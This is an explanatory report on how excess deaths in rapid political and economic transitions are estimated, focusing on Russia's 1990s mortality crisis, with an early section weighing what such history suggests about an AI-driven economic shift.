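# Deaths and disorder in rapid political and economic transitions, and what they suggest about an AI-driven economic shift

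## How transition deaths are counted, and why they are compared with AI

A regime transition replaces, within a few years, the rules that govern a country or its economy. Examples include the end of British rule in India in 1947, the fall of communism in Europe after 1989, and the overthrow of Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq in 2003. Some transitions have killed very large numbers of people, at times without any war, and demographers and economists have spent decades working out how many died and why. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have turned to this history because they think AI could change economies at a similar speed.

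The speed of a transition does not by itself explain much about how many people die. The communist countries of Europe gave up central planning and one-party rule within a few years of one another, but their death tolls differed widely. Cornia (2022), in *Transition, Recession and Mortality Crisis in the Former Soviet Bloc*, compared deaths with the number expected if yearly deaths had stayed at their 1989 level. It estimated that the transition caused about 18 million deaths across the region between 1989 and 2014, about 12 million of them in Russia. By the same method, five Central European countries had about 730,000 fewer deaths than expected over those 25 years. Poland had roughly 30,000 extra deaths in 1990 and 1991, and Hungary had 7,000 in 1992 and 1993, but death rates then fell in both countries. Any explanation of the difference across the region depends on these estimates, which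 are not direct counts of deaths caused by the transition.

### Excess deaths and the baseline

No doctor writes "transition" on a death certificate. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected had the event not happened. The assumed course of mortality without the event is the baseline, and the sum is a subtraction:

excess deaths = deaths that occurred − deaths expected under the baseline

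The researcher first chooses a baseline, which may be the last normal year, the average of several years, a continuation of the earlier trend, or the death rate of comparable countries. The researcher then takes the number of actual deaths from official registers, or from household surveys where there are no registers, and subtracts the deaths expected under the baseline. The researcher should also state how much the result would change if the inputs were wrong.

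In a hypothetical country, annual deaths fell by 2,000 a year over the five years before a transition, from 108,000 to 100,000. The registers then recorded 110,000, 115,000 and 108,000 deaths in the three years of the transition, and nobody disputes these counts. One demographer assumes that, without the transition, deaths in each of those three years would have matched the average for the five years before the transition. Another assumes that deaths would have kept falling by 2,000 a year.

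| Year of transition | Recorded deaths | Expected (average) | Excess | Expected (trend) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110,000 | 104,000 | 6,000 | 98,000 | 12,000 |
| 2 | 115,000 | 104,000 | 11,000 | 96,000 | 19,000 |
| 3 | 108,000 | 104,000 | 4,000 | 94,000 | 14,000 |
| Total | 333,000 | 312,000 | 21,000 | 288,000 | 45,000 |

The second total is more than twice the first because the two demographers disagree about what would have happened without the transition. Better death records would not settle that disagreement.

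Real estimates vary just as much with the method used. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Excess Mortality due to the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Nepomuceno, Klimkin and colleagues (2022) recalculated the excess for 26 countries in 2020 using several methods. With age-standardised death rates, which treat every population as if it had the same mix of ages, a simple average of earlier years gave a lower excess than the trend methods in every country. In Lithuania it was nearly four times lower, and adding a trend to the average moved the country from eleventh place to first. They recommend a baseline with a trend, and age-standardised rates for comparing countries.

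Cornia's 18 million meets neither standard, because it holds yearly deaths at the 1989 number. An ageing population has more deaths each year even without a crisis, so this baseline inflates the toll. It also ignores any improvement that would have happened anyway, which lowers the toll, though much of the region had seen little improvement before then. Cornia lacked age-standardised rates for all 21 countries, and roughly estimated that at least 80% of the total, or more than 14 million deaths, came from higher death rates at given ages. The total also depends on the period counted. IZA World of Labor's *The mortality crisis in transition economies* gives ten million for 1990 to 2000, a period that ends before Russia's second wave of deaths was over.

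Estimates of excess deaths can use different baselines partly because they cover different dates. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID policy* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed estimates for the infection wave of winter 2022–23. National estimates ranged from 0.71 to 1.87 million excess deaths. The lowest came from subtracting 2.2 million expected deaths from a total of 2.9 million, and the highest from subtracting 1.3 million from 3.17 million. The lower estimate covered three months and all ages, while the higher one covered two months and only people aged 30 or over, which accounts for a good deal of the gap in expected deaths. The higher estimate had a 95% interval of 0.71 to 4.43 million, with a lower bound almost exactly equal to the lowest estimate.

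Estimates of excess deaths in the war that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1998 depend heavily on the assumed baseline death rate. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, ran five mortality surveys there and put excess deaths from August 1998 to April 2007 at 5.4 million. In the last survey, 2.2 people in every thousand were dying each month. The organisation used the sub-Saharan African average of 1.5 as its baseline, which leaves an excess of 0.7. The Human Security Report, a research project on trends in war, considered that average far too low for one of the continent's poorest countries and proposed 2.0, which leaves 0.2. Raising the baseline by a third removes more than two thirds of the excess because the excess is small compared with the baseline. When the project recalculated the excess deaths for the last three surveys with its higher baseline,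 the total fell from more than 2.8 million to under 900,000, as African Arguments' *Human Security Report* (2010) post recounts.

Congo Research Group's *How many people really died in Congo* (2010) supports the aid organisation's lower baseline, citing a government figure of 1.3 for 1984 and a UNICEF figure of 1.2 for 1996. Kapend, Bijak and Hinde (2020), in *The Democratic Republic of the Congo armed conflict 1998-2004*, put the 1984 census figure nearer 1.6 and argued that the country's decline since then had probably pushed it up. They also objected that the first two surveys sampled mainly the war-torn east and that the organisation then applied the results to the whole country. Earlier estimates of the toll ran from 0.2 to 5.4 million. Kapend and colleagues projected the population with and without the war, under several sets of assumptions, and arrived at 1 to 1.9 million. Their range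 is the safer guide, but their no-war projection assumes that death rates moved in a straight line from their 1984 level to their 2007 level. If the war was still raising mortality in 2007, the baseline includes some of the war's effect.

### Life expectancy, and deaths without violence

A country's death toll depends on the size of its population and the ages of its people. Life expectancy at birth removes both influences. It is the average age at death of a hypothetical group of newborns who live their whole lives at one year's death rates, facing that year's infant death rate in their first twelve months, its rate for forty-year-olds when they reach forty, and so on. It doesn't forecast how long real babies will live, because death rates will change as they grow up. Because it uses a single year's rates, it is sensitive to sudden shocks. Brainerd and Cutler's *Autopsy on an Empire* reports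 that Russian men's life expectancy fell from 64.2 years in 1989 to 57.6 in 1994.

Calculating life expectancy requires deaths by age and sex, and in a war even the total may be uncertain. In *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated total deaths in Gaza by dividing reported deaths by a reporting rate. If officials record 60% of deaths, for example, 30,000 reported deaths imply 50,000 actual deaths. Since the true rate is unknown, they varied it over a plausible range and carried that variation through to the result. They estimated that life expectancy in Gaza fell from about 75 years before the war to 42.3 in 2023, with a 95% interval of 39.4 to 45.0, although the war took up only the last three months of that year. Assuming less under-reporting raised the estimate by about ten years, well outside that interval, which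 covers only the uncertainty included in the model.

Conflict causes direct deaths, from violence, and indirect deaths, from the hunger, disease or lost care that follow. Indirect deaths are usually far more numerous. In the International Rescue Committee's first four surveys in the Congo, violence caused fewer than one in ten deaths, and malaria, diarrhoea, pneumonia and malnutrition caused most of the rest. In *Estimating indirect mortality impacts of armed conflict in civilian populations*, Jawad, Hone and colleagues (2020) looked for indirect deaths in 193 countries from 1990 to 2017, using death rates that excluded battle deaths. *The impacts of war on health, human rights, and the environment* compares an estimate of 29.4 million indirect deaths over that period, about a million a year, with some 50,000 recorded deaths a year in conflicts involving states.

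In principle, investigators can list direct deaths by name. They can estimate indirect deaths only by subtracting direct deaths and the baseline, the number of deaths expected anyway, from all deaths. Indirect deaths are therefore less certain, and they make up the larger part of most war tolls. A transition without war has few direct deaths, so nearly its whole toll depends on the baseline.

### From past transitions to AI

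The argument from this history to AI is easier to judge with its premises laid out.

1. Several transitions that took only a few years raised death rates sharply or set off large-scale violence.
2. They did so through mechanisms that can recur, such as lost work and income, failing public services, and contests over who rules.
3. AI may take over a large share of paid work within years, and this could set the same mechanisms going.
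4. Existing protections may not be enough to stop them.

Therefore an AI-driven economic shift could cause many deaths and much disorder, even if it leaves later generations better off.

The first premise is secure. The second is harder to establish, because a mechanism that caused deaths in one country may have had little effect in another. *Societal consequences of AI-induced labour-demand shocks* (London, 2026) draws on two cases. In American factory regions that lost work to Chinese imports, little money came to replace lost wages, and deaths from drug overdoses and similar causes rose. In East Germany after reunification, West Germany paid for benefits and pensions on a vast scale, and mortality fell despite mass unemployment. London concluded that income transfers may prevent the deaths but leave political anger in place. On that reading, job loss is dangerous mainly when combined with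 other conditions, such as a lack of replacement income.

David Manheim's essay *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (2026) looks at past technologies instead of changes of regime. It responds to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that AI resembles earlier technological revolutions. Manheim agrees but argues that those revolutions harmed most of the people who lived through them. Farming brought more food and then, by Manheim's account, some ten thousand years of worse health and shorter lives. Industrialization made goods cheaper, but mortality rose in the crowded, polluted towns of mid-nineteenth-century Britain, especially among children. Most of the benefits went to later generations. Because the first effects were good in both cases and the harm came later, Manheim gives little weight to the mild effects of AI so far.

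Manheim acknowledges that vaccines, sanitation and infection control are exceptions, since they helped people immediately and kept helping. The proposed explanation for the difference is that technologies which change production and coordination tend to strengthen people who are already powerful, at others' expense, before the gains spread.

Manheim's forecast is narrower than the essay's title. It applies only if, by 2040, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) exists and even transhumanists, who welcome such technology, agree that the future has turned out at least moderately good. In that case, Manheim offers 2:1 odds, a probability of about two thirds, that people will widely agree some period along the way was clearly net negative. The odds don't cover futures that end badly, and "net negative" could mean a few years of unemployment and riots or millions of deaths, so the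 forecast doesn't provide an estimate of mortality.

The supporting evidence is thin, as the essay partly concedes. To extend the argument beyond farming and industry, Manheim asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations, and then whether there was a plausible case that each had harmed most of those affected in the near term. He reports that a neutral version of the second question had produced no harms, and calls the final wording leading. Readers objected that electricity and the telephone had benefited people from early on, and that modern institutions anticipate trouble better than those of 1840. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* also disputes the gloomy account of British industry, reporting that between 1760 and 1860 the number of Britons in work grew from 4.5 million to 12 million, and that wages rose slowly, but no more slowly than in the previous half-century.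 These figures are good evidence against mass unemployment but not against high mortality in the towns, since people with steady work could still die young of cholera.

Manheim also has deeper doubts about forecasting from past frequencies, which requires deciding which past events are of the same kind (the reference-class problem). Farming and steam belong in the class if AI is a technological revolution, but not if it is more like the arrival of a cleverer species. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is closer to the second view. The group expects AI to begin improving itself in a runaway loop within two to ten years, after which ordinary precedents would be a poor guide. Even if the class is right, its members are so few and so different that a forecaster's opinion of AI can easily outweigh the historical frequency. Scholars who compare AI with nuclear weapons have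 met the same problem. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of that literature, cites a warning by Zaidi and Dafoe about reasoning from a single case and from a record that may be biased.

These doubts weaken estimates of how often transitions end in disaster more than they weaken explanations of how transitions cause deaths. Two or three technological revolutions are too few to give a reliable rate of disaster. But a family that cannot buy food is in the same position whether it lost its wage because of a famine, a privatisation or a machine, and researchers can establish from past transitions when that position becomes fatal.

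### Choosing the cases

Comparing AI with past transitions is useful only if the cases are well chosen. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on superintelligence, lists thirteen ways in which superintelligent systems could go wrong and pairs each with historical episodes in which a similar pattern caused serious harm, such as the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and the rise of the East India Company. A list like this shows that such harm can happen, but not how often, because it includes only harmful episodes.

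Picking transitions because many people died in them is a common mistake, and it produces the same error. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nine out of ten deadly transitions involved mass job loss, and so did 36 out of 90 quiet ones. Of the 45 transitions with mass job loss, nine were deadly, or one in five. Of the 55 without it, one was deadly. Job loss would still be a warning sign, but a far weaker one than it would seem from the deadly cases alone.

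A change of government, a fall in output and a new technology are also easy to confuse. Russia in the 1990s had a change of government and a fall in output, while industrial Britain had new technology and growing output. The shift that London describes also involves new technology, with production steady or rising while employment and pay fall. If Russians died because the state stopped working, their deaths are weak evidence about what AI would do in a rich country with a functioning government. They are much stronger evidence if people died because they had lost their jobs and their standing.

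Separating these causes requires cases with few deaths, because in most of the deadly ones several things went wrong at once. East Germany changed its government and lost a large share of its jobs, yet its people lived longer. The comparison should therefore include it on the same terms as Russia, along with Hungary and the rich democracies where factories closed but governments stayed in place.

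## Russia after 1991: deaths among working-age men

The Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, and within months Russia's new government had freed most prices and begun to privatize state enterprises. Between 1989 and 1994, men's life expectancy fell by 6.6 years and women's by 3.3. Russia registered nearly all deaths throughout, so demographers accept the fall as real, but they disagree about its cause. The two main explanations are dislocation, in which job loss, insecurity and the stress they caused drove the deaths, and alcohol supply, in which cheap alcohol and established drinking habits did.

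### Who died, and of what

This mortality crisis hit people of working age hardest, rather than infants and old people as is usual. Brainerd and Cutler report that between 1989 and 1994 the death rate rose by 74% among men aged 35 to 44, 25% among men aged 65 to 74, and 14% among those aged 75 to 84. Death rates of children under 14 hardly changed. Women's death rates also rose most at ages 35 to 44.

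The 74% figure is probably too low. *Mortality in Russia Since the Fall of the Soviet Union* (Brainerd, 2021) reports a rise of 106% for men aged 35 to 39 and 116% for men aged 40 to 44. The earlier paper seems to report changes in natural logarithms as if they were percentages, since it calls a log change of 0.450 in alcohol consumption a 45% increase. A log change of 0.74 is a rise of 110%, which fits the later figures. The two papers also differ on infant mortality, though either change is small compared with the doubling of deaths among men around forty. The earlier paper reports a fall between 1989 and 1994, while the later one reports a rise from 17.8 to 19.9 deaths per 1,000 births between 1991 and 1993, followed by a long decline.

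Cardiovascular disease, mainly heart attacks and strokes, accounted for 42% of the rise in men's death rate. Another 33% came from external causes, which include accidents, poisoning, suicide and homicide. The large role of heart disease puzzled researchers because it normally develops over decades, but here it surged within three years.

Homicides also increased. Brainerd notes that in the early 1990s the former Soviet Union had the highest homicide and suicide rates in the world in some age groups. But homicide made up 4.7% of the rise in men's death rate, about the same as suicide (4.5%) and less than accidental alcohol poisoning (7%). The true share may be somewhat higher, since Russian statistics probably under-record external causes and some violent deaths had no specified cause. Homicide would still account for a small part of the increase in deaths, which came mostly from illness,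 accidents and drink.

The deaths were concentrated among people with little schooling. In a household survey covering 1995 to 2001, 1.86% of people aged 30 to 55 with only primary education died each year, compared with 0.23% of those with higher education.

Male life expectancy also fell in Russia's western neighbours in the former Soviet Union. Between 1989 and 1994, it dropped by 4.6 years in Estonia, 4.5 in Latvia and 3.3 in Belarus. Across the post-communist countries, death rates tended to rise more where output fell further, with a correlation of −0.60 over those five years. Russia's death rate rose more than its fall in output would predict. From 1994 to 2000 the correlation was only −0.13, so a shrinking economy alone is a poor explanation for the changes in death rates.

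### Six suspects

Brainerd and Cutler tested six possible causes of the crisis: medical care, the usual risk factors for heart disease, alcohol, diet, material deprivation and psychological stress. They used data from up to 23 post-communist countries to check whether men's death rates had risen most where a suspected cause had changed most. They also used a survey that followed Russian households from 1994, in which 432 men died. A factor could explain the crisis only if it raised the risk of death and had grown worse in the 1990s. Smoking met only the first condition, because male smokers' odds of dying were 60% higher than non-smokers', but the share of men who smoked stayed at about 60%.

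Emergency treatment seems to have held up, even though public funding for medical care had shrunk and hospitals were charging more patients. This makes worse care a less likely cause of the rise in deaths. In the Siberian city of Novosibirsk, stroke deaths rose because more people had strokes, while the share of stroke patients who died did not change between 1987 and 1994. Deaths in childbirth, which competent care can almost always prevent, rose from 49.0 per 100,000 births in 1989 to 53.3 in 1995, then fell to 39.7 by 2000.

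Diet may have contributed briefly to the rise in deaths. Russians ate less fruit and fewer vegetables in the worst years, and by one estimate this accounted for 28% of the rise in cardiovascular deaths between 1992 and 1994. Over the whole decade, the change in diet explained no more than about 3% of the rise in mortality. Hunger was not the cause. The proportion of underweight Russians stayed the same, and men in households that were poor, or that had sold belongings to buy food, were not significantly more likely to die than other men of similar income and health.

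That left alcohol and stress. Alcohol consumption rose by 25 to 30% between 1992 and 1994, after its price had fallen sharply relative to other goods. The authors estimated its contribution with a simple formula, in which every change is a log change:

share explained = (effect of alcohol on mortality × Russia's rise in alcohol use) ÷ Russia's rise in mortality

Increased alcohol use explained 34% of the rise in Russia's mortality from external causes. In the cross-country data, the effect of alcohol use on this mortality was 0.432. Russia's alcohol use rose by 0.450, and multiplying the two figures gives a predicted rise in mortality of 0.194, compared with an actual rise of 0.565. For deaths from all causes, the same method gave a share of about 25%, and the household survey gave 22%.

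The last two figures agree, but both have weaknesses. The estimated effect of 0.432 had a standard error of 0.379, so the true effect could easily be zero. The household survey found no link between drinking and cardiovascular deaths, the largest part of the mortality crisis. It also missed the deaths of men who lived alone, because it relied on surviving household members to report deaths.

The evidence on stress is more indirect. Russia's minimum wage fell from 30–35% of the average wage in the late 1980s to under 6% by 2000, while Poland and Hungary kept theirs at 34% and 42%. Mortality rose more in countries where the minimum wage fell further, which would account for 34% of the rise in Russia. Poverty itself did not predict death, so Brainerd and Cutler concluded that fear of destitution was raising mortality. But a government that lets its minimum wage collapse is probably failing in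 other ways too, so the fall in the minimum wage may partly reflect weak state capacity. In surveys, Russians' average expectations about their own future barely changed while deaths rose sharply, which also fits the theory badly.

In the final estimate, alcohol accounted for a quarter of the rise in deaths, stress accounted for another quarter, and about half was unexplained. Sixteen years later, Brainerd found a broad consensus that alcohol and stress were the main causes, but still described the causes as only partly understood. Researchers have no high-quality survey that followed the same Russians from before the transition to after it.

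### Cheap vodka and the end of Gorbachev's campaign

In 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev began a campaign against drinking. The state cut the production and sale of alcohol and raised its price, and life expectancy increased by nearly three years. The campaign ended in 1988. By 1991 consumption had returned to its pre-campaign level, according to Medical Xpress' *Research casts sober light on Russia's mortality crisis* (2011).

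*The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis* (Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller, 2012) argues that the end of the campaign caused much of the rise in deaths that people later blamed on capitalism. Yearly figures for Russia's regions, assembled from archives, show that deaths fell substantially during the campaign. The regions where drinking and deaths had fallen most then saw the largest increases in deaths in the early 1990s. Other Soviet republics and Eastern European countries showed a similar pattern, in proportion to their exposure to the campaign.

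The proposed mechanism is catch-up mortality. The campaign kept alive some heavy drinkers who would otherwise have died in the late 1980s. When vodka became easy to get again, those men began to die alongside the men who would have died in the early 1990s anyway, so deaths temporarily rose above their old level. The paper attributes 32% to 49% of the crisis to the campaign's end.

Part of this effect comes from the choice of baseline. The campaign had temporarily lowered deaths by 1989 and 1990, so measuring excess deaths from either year counts the loss of that gain as new damage. The size of the estimate is plausible. If men had gained about three years of life expectancy from the campaign and lost all of them after 1989, that would account for a little under half of their 6.6-year fall.

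Comparing regions is better than comparing countries because all the regions had the same national government, currency and laws. Brainerd knew of no other study in economics that could credibly identify the causal effect of any single factor on the crisis. *The end of the Soviet Union's anti-alcohol campaign* (2013), by the same three authors, notes that the hardest-drinking regions had the larger spike in deaths. But those regions would also have suffered most if fear and idleness had driven men to drink in 1992, or if vodka had become cheap for reasons unrelated to the campaign. The regional pattern is therefore strong evidence that alcohol contributed to the deaths, but weaker evidence that the end of the campaign in 1988 set them off.

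The timing also fits this explanation poorly. Alcohol consumption had recovered by 1991, but men had lost less than a year of life expectancy by then. They lost about six years between 1991 and 1994. Catch-up deaths could explain some of the delay. But Danilova, Shkolnikov and colleagues found in *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* (2020) that life expectancy changed in the same year as harmful drinking. They used alcohol-poisoning deaths as an index of harmful drinking because official sales figures omit home-made spirits and the aftershave and medicinal tinctures that some Russians drank. Poisoning caused fewer than 2% of deaths, too few to change life expectancy much on their own. Yet between 1984 and 2003, yearly changes in poisoning deaths and in men's life expectancy had a correlation of −0.95, and each additional poisoning death per 100,000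 men was associated with a loss of about 0.13 years of life expectancy.

An increase in the supply of cheap alcohol after 1991 fits this record better than the end of the anti-alcohol campaign alone. The state very quickly gave up its controls on alcohol production and sale, and kiosks selling cheap spirits spread through the cities. Brainerd cites an estimate that the real price of vodka fell by 77% between 1990 and 1994.

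Alcohol may also explain part of the puzzle about heart disease. An analysis of 25,000 Siberian autopsies, which Brainerd also cites, found lethal or near-lethal alcohol levels in 21% of the men whose deaths doctors had attributed to cardiovascular disease. Estimates of alcohol's total toll vary widely. Zaridze and colleagues, who studied deaths in three Siberian cities, attributed 59% of deaths among men aged 15 to 54 to drinking. *The burden of disease in Russia from 1980 to 2016* gives 34% for men aged 15 to 49, and suggests that the Siberian estimate is high because drinking was heavier there and because it assumed too strong a link between alcohol and injuries. Both figures are shares of all deaths in these age groups, so neither measures how much of the rise after 1991 was due to alcohol.

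### The dispute over mass privatisation

The best-known version of the dislocation explanation is that mass privatisation raised death rates. Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, compared death rates of men aged 15 to 59 across post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They defined mass privatisation as the transfer of at least a quarter of large state enterprises to private owners within two years, through vouchers and giveaways to managers and workers. After allowing for changes in income, the freeing of prices and trade, and other differences between countries, they found that mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8% rise in men's death rates (95% interval 7.9 to 17.7%). It was also associated with a 56% rise in male unemployment, which they proposed as one way privatisation led to deaths.

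They also found that membership of social organisations seemed to protect people. The link between privatisation and mortality weakened as membership rose, and it was no longer statistically significant in countries where more than 45% of the population belonged to at least one organisation. In those countries, privatisation was associated with an estimated 3.4% rise in mortality, with an interval from −5.4% to 12.3%. That range is compatible with complete protection, but also with an effect nearly as large as the overall one. If membership was also more common in Central Europe than in the former Soviet Union, the result may partly reflect other differences between the two regions.

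Earle and Gehlbach reanalysed the data in *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis* (2010) and concluded that the link between mass privatisation and mortality was not robust. Their letter to the Lancet, *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010), describes three changes to the original model. They recoded mass privatisation because the original coding did not match its published definition, allowed one or two years for privatisation to affect deaths, and let each country have its own long-term mortality trend. Any one of these changes substantially weakened the correlation, and any two removed it. With a two-year delay and separate country trends, privatisation appeared to lower mortality. Earle and Gehlbach also found no effect of privatisation on mortality across Russia's regions and little evidence that unemployment was the mechanism.

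In *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?*, Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski (2010) used the same data and reached the same conclusion. They too found problems in the data and objected to the assumed timing.

In a reply with the same title as the letter, Stuckler, King and McKee (2010) angrily accused both groups of "data torture" and of making biologically implausible assumptions. They also said that authors in both groups had taken money from organisations that supported privatisation and had not declared it. Even if the funding charge is fair, it does not affect whether a one-year delay is reasonable.

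Neither side has a decisive argument about the delay. Deaths can follow heavy drinking within the same year, as Danilova and colleagues found, so an immediate effect is possible. But a new owner usually needs time to dismiss workers or close a clinic. Allowing each country its own trend is a sensible precaution, though it may also remove part of a real effect that builds up gradually. The result is weak evidence because it depends so heavily on which defensible choices researchers make, and a few dozen countries that changed almost everything at once are unlikely to provide stronger evidence.

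### Twenty one-company towns

*The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) later made the comparison within Russia, among towns where a single enterprise dominated employment. Such an enterprise often provided housing, health care and day care as well as wages, so its sale could disrupt most of a family's life. King, Stuckler and McKee co-wrote the study, so it does not come from a neutral party.

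The researchers chose towns in European Russia with between 5,000 and 100,000 people in 1991. In ten "fast" towns, the main enterprise transferred at least 90% of its shares to private owners within two consecutive years between 1992 and 1998. In ten "slow" towns, it transferred less than half in any two consecutive years of that period. They left out towns in between. They paired each fast town with a slow one that had looked similar at the start, on measures including population, income, health provision, pollution, alcohol poisoning and the death rate.

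No register linked individual deaths to the sale of local firms, so between November 2014 and March 2015 the team interviewed 13,932 residents about their parents, their two eldest siblings, and their first husbands or long-term partners. The main analysis of men covered 12,086 of these relatives, who were aged 20 to 69 in 1992 and had lived in the towns for most of the 1990s. By the end of 1998, 10.6% of the men in the fast towns had died, compared with 9.3% in the slow ones, a difference of about 14 deaths per thousand men over seven years.

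| Group and period | Allowing for | Higher mortality in fast towns | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, 1992–98 | Age | 15% | 3 to 29% |
| Men, 1992–98 | Age, education, occupation | 17% | 5 to 31% |
| Men, 1992–98 | All of these, plus hardship, marital status, drinking and smoking | 13% | 1 to 26% |
| Men, first five years after privatisation began | Age, education, occupation | 21% | 8 to 37% |
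| Men, 1999–2006 | Age, education, occupation | 18% | 8 to 30% |
| Women, 1992–98 | As for men in the third row | 18% | −3 to 43% |

The 13% in the third row is the study's main result. The estimate for women is similar, but far fewer women died, and the interval includes no effect.

Two further checks support a causal reading. Mortality did not differ between the two groups of towns between 1985 and 1991, before any privatisation. It also did not differ later among relatives who had spent much of the 1990s living elsewhere. If families in the fast towns had simply been less healthy, a gap should have appeared in at least one of these comparisons.

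These checks do not remove all of the design's weaknesses. Respondents were recalling events from 20 to 25 years earlier. Families with no survivors could not take part. People who had moved away were excluded, which could bias the result in either direction. The matching covered only what the researchers could measure, and with 20 towns, an unmeasured difference in a few could affect the result. The researchers argue that politics, not economic weakness, determined how fast a firm was sold, but could not test this for each town. They also had no local data on vodka prices or social benefits.

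The drinking data are flawed because interviewers recorded dead men's habits as they were at death, but survivors' habits as they were up to two decades after the crisis. Former drinkers in the study were 38% less likely to have died than men who drank a couple of times a year. Quitting may have helped them survive, but men who lived longer also had more time to quit. And if privatisation killed men partly by driving them to drink, adjusting for drinking removes some of the effect the study was trying to measure. For both reasons, the 17% in the second row may be a better guide than the headline figure.

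Even that would explain only a modest part of the crisis. Grigoriev, Jasilionis and colleagues (2026), in *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region*, report that the age-standardised death rate of Russian men aged 20 to 64 rose 68% between 1990 and 1994, from 1,113 to 1,875 per 100,000, which is far more than the 13 or 17% gap between fast- and slow-privatising towns. But men in the slow towns also lived through hyperinflation and unpaid wages, and a comparison between towns cannot detect harm that both groups shared. It measures only the effect of rapid privatisation, so the total toll of dislocation may have been larger. Scheiring and colleagues have since compared Hungarian and Russian towns in a similar way.

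### How both explanations can hold

Two causes can multiply each other's effects, so the shares of deaths attributed to each can add up to more than 100%. The two explanations seem to conflict partly because their supporters report shares of the same total.

In an invented example, 100 men in a town die each year in normal times. Cheap vodka alone would raise the number to 120, and dislocation alone would raise it to 115. Together they would raise it to 170, because men who have lost their work drink far more when vodka costs almost nothing. Without cheap vodka, 55 of the 70 extra deaths would be avoided, and without dislocation, 50 would be. One researcher could therefore correctly attribute 79% of the extra deaths to vodka while another correctly attributed 71% to dislocation.

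Cheap alcohol and social upheaval probably combined to raise deaths among working-age men in Russia. Danilova and colleagues blame the rise in harmful drinking on the arrival of cheap alcohol just as people lost jobs, savings and police protection. Azarova and colleagues likewise expect alcohol to be one of the ways rapid privatisation led to deaths. They cite earlier research on Russian regions with high labour turnover, where much of the excess mortality was related to alcohol.

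Each explanation is also insufficient on its own. The end of Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign cannot easily account for the second wave of deaths, which began after the financial crisis of 1998 and cut men's life expectancy from 61.3 years to 58.5 by 2002. Alcohol also does not readily explain why deaths rose in Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan, which have Muslim traditions. Dislocation cannot explain why deaths fell sharply after 1985, when the state restricted vodka but left job security unchanged. Job loss was also widespread in Central Europe in the 1990s, without deaths on the Russian scale.

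Researchers still disagree about how much the transition was to blame for the deaths. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that the move to capitalism and democracy was less lethal than people commonly suggest. This follows for deaths that the end of Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign would have caused under any government, but not for deaths from the cheap vodka of 1992 to 1994. The transition included the abolition of state controls on alcohol, which a government could have kept while freeing the price of bread.

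### The recovery, and the map after 2003

Men's life expectancy stayed near 59 years from 2000 to 2005 and then rose quickly. By 2019, life expectancy had reached 68.2 years for men and 78.2 for women, the highest in Russia's history. The COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the improvement. *COVID-19 and excess mortality in Russia* estimates about 1.03 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

Deaths fell while the government was tightening its controls on alcohol, but this did not settle the argument about alcohol's role. From 2006 the government tracked alcohol through the supply chain, made licences costly, and required producers to make industrial alcohol undrinkable. Higher taxes helped more than double the price of a half-litre of vodka between 2010 and 2014. *Preventable mortality in the Russian Federation* credits such measures with part of the improvement, but *The Huge Reduction in Adult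 Male Mortality in Belarus and Russia* reports that alcohol-related deaths began to fall before the main measures took effect.

Brainerd tried to isolate the effect of the 2006 alcohol controls by comparing regions with high and low alcohol consumption in 1990. After 2006, men's deaths from external causes fell somewhat faster in the heavy-drinking regions, though the difference was barely significant. Deaths from alcohol poisoning, which the controls should have affected most directly, showed no difference.

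Danilova and colleagues estimate that men gained about 3.5 years of life expectancy between 2003 and 2017 through less harmful drinking, and another 5.4 years for unrelated reasons. They link the second gain to better cardiac care and improved control of smoking and blood pressure, especially among older people. In the two decades before 2003, changes in harmful drinking had accounted for nearly all the fluctuation in life expectancy. The recovery therefore had different causes from the crisis, and researchers cannot explain either as simply the reverse of the other.

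Russia's neighbours recovered at different speeds. Grigoriev and colleagues mapped deaths of men aged 20 to 64 in 2,320 districts and cities across 12 former communist countries, comparing roughly 2003–05 with 2017–19. In the former Soviet areas, the average death rate fell from 1,823 to 1,101 per 100,000. These figures give a fall of 40%, not the two thirds stated in the paper's text. In the Central and Eastern European areas, the average fell from 705 to 529, so the rate in the former Soviet areas was still about twice as high in 2017–19.

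Much of the geographic pattern of mortality hardly changed. Mortality differed sharply across Poland's border with Belarus and Ukraine in the first period, and even more sharply in the second. The worst clusters in the former Soviet group remained in north-western and western Russia. The authors link this pattern to drinking habits that long predate the transition, since the ethnically Russian provinces of the Tsarist empire already had higher alcohol-related mortality in the late nineteenth century than its Baltic, Belarusian and Ukrainian provinces.

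That history helps explain why cheap vodka was so dangerous in these places, but not why deaths rose when they did. Old habits do not double a death rate in five years without a new shock. The maps also begin in 2003 and leave out Russia east of the Urals, so they cannot show whether the deaths of 1992 to 1994 had the same geographic pattern.

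## East Germany and Hungary after 1989: mass job loss with fewer deaths

East Germany changed its government and economy faster than Russia did, and it lost a much larger share of its jobs. The Berlin Wall opened in November 1989. In July 1990 East Germany switched to the West German mark with no transition period, and in October it joined the Federal Republic and adopted its laws and social insurance. According to the document collection German History in Documents and Images, East German companies suddenly faced global competition they were unprepared for, and their trade with former partners in the communist bloc collapsed.

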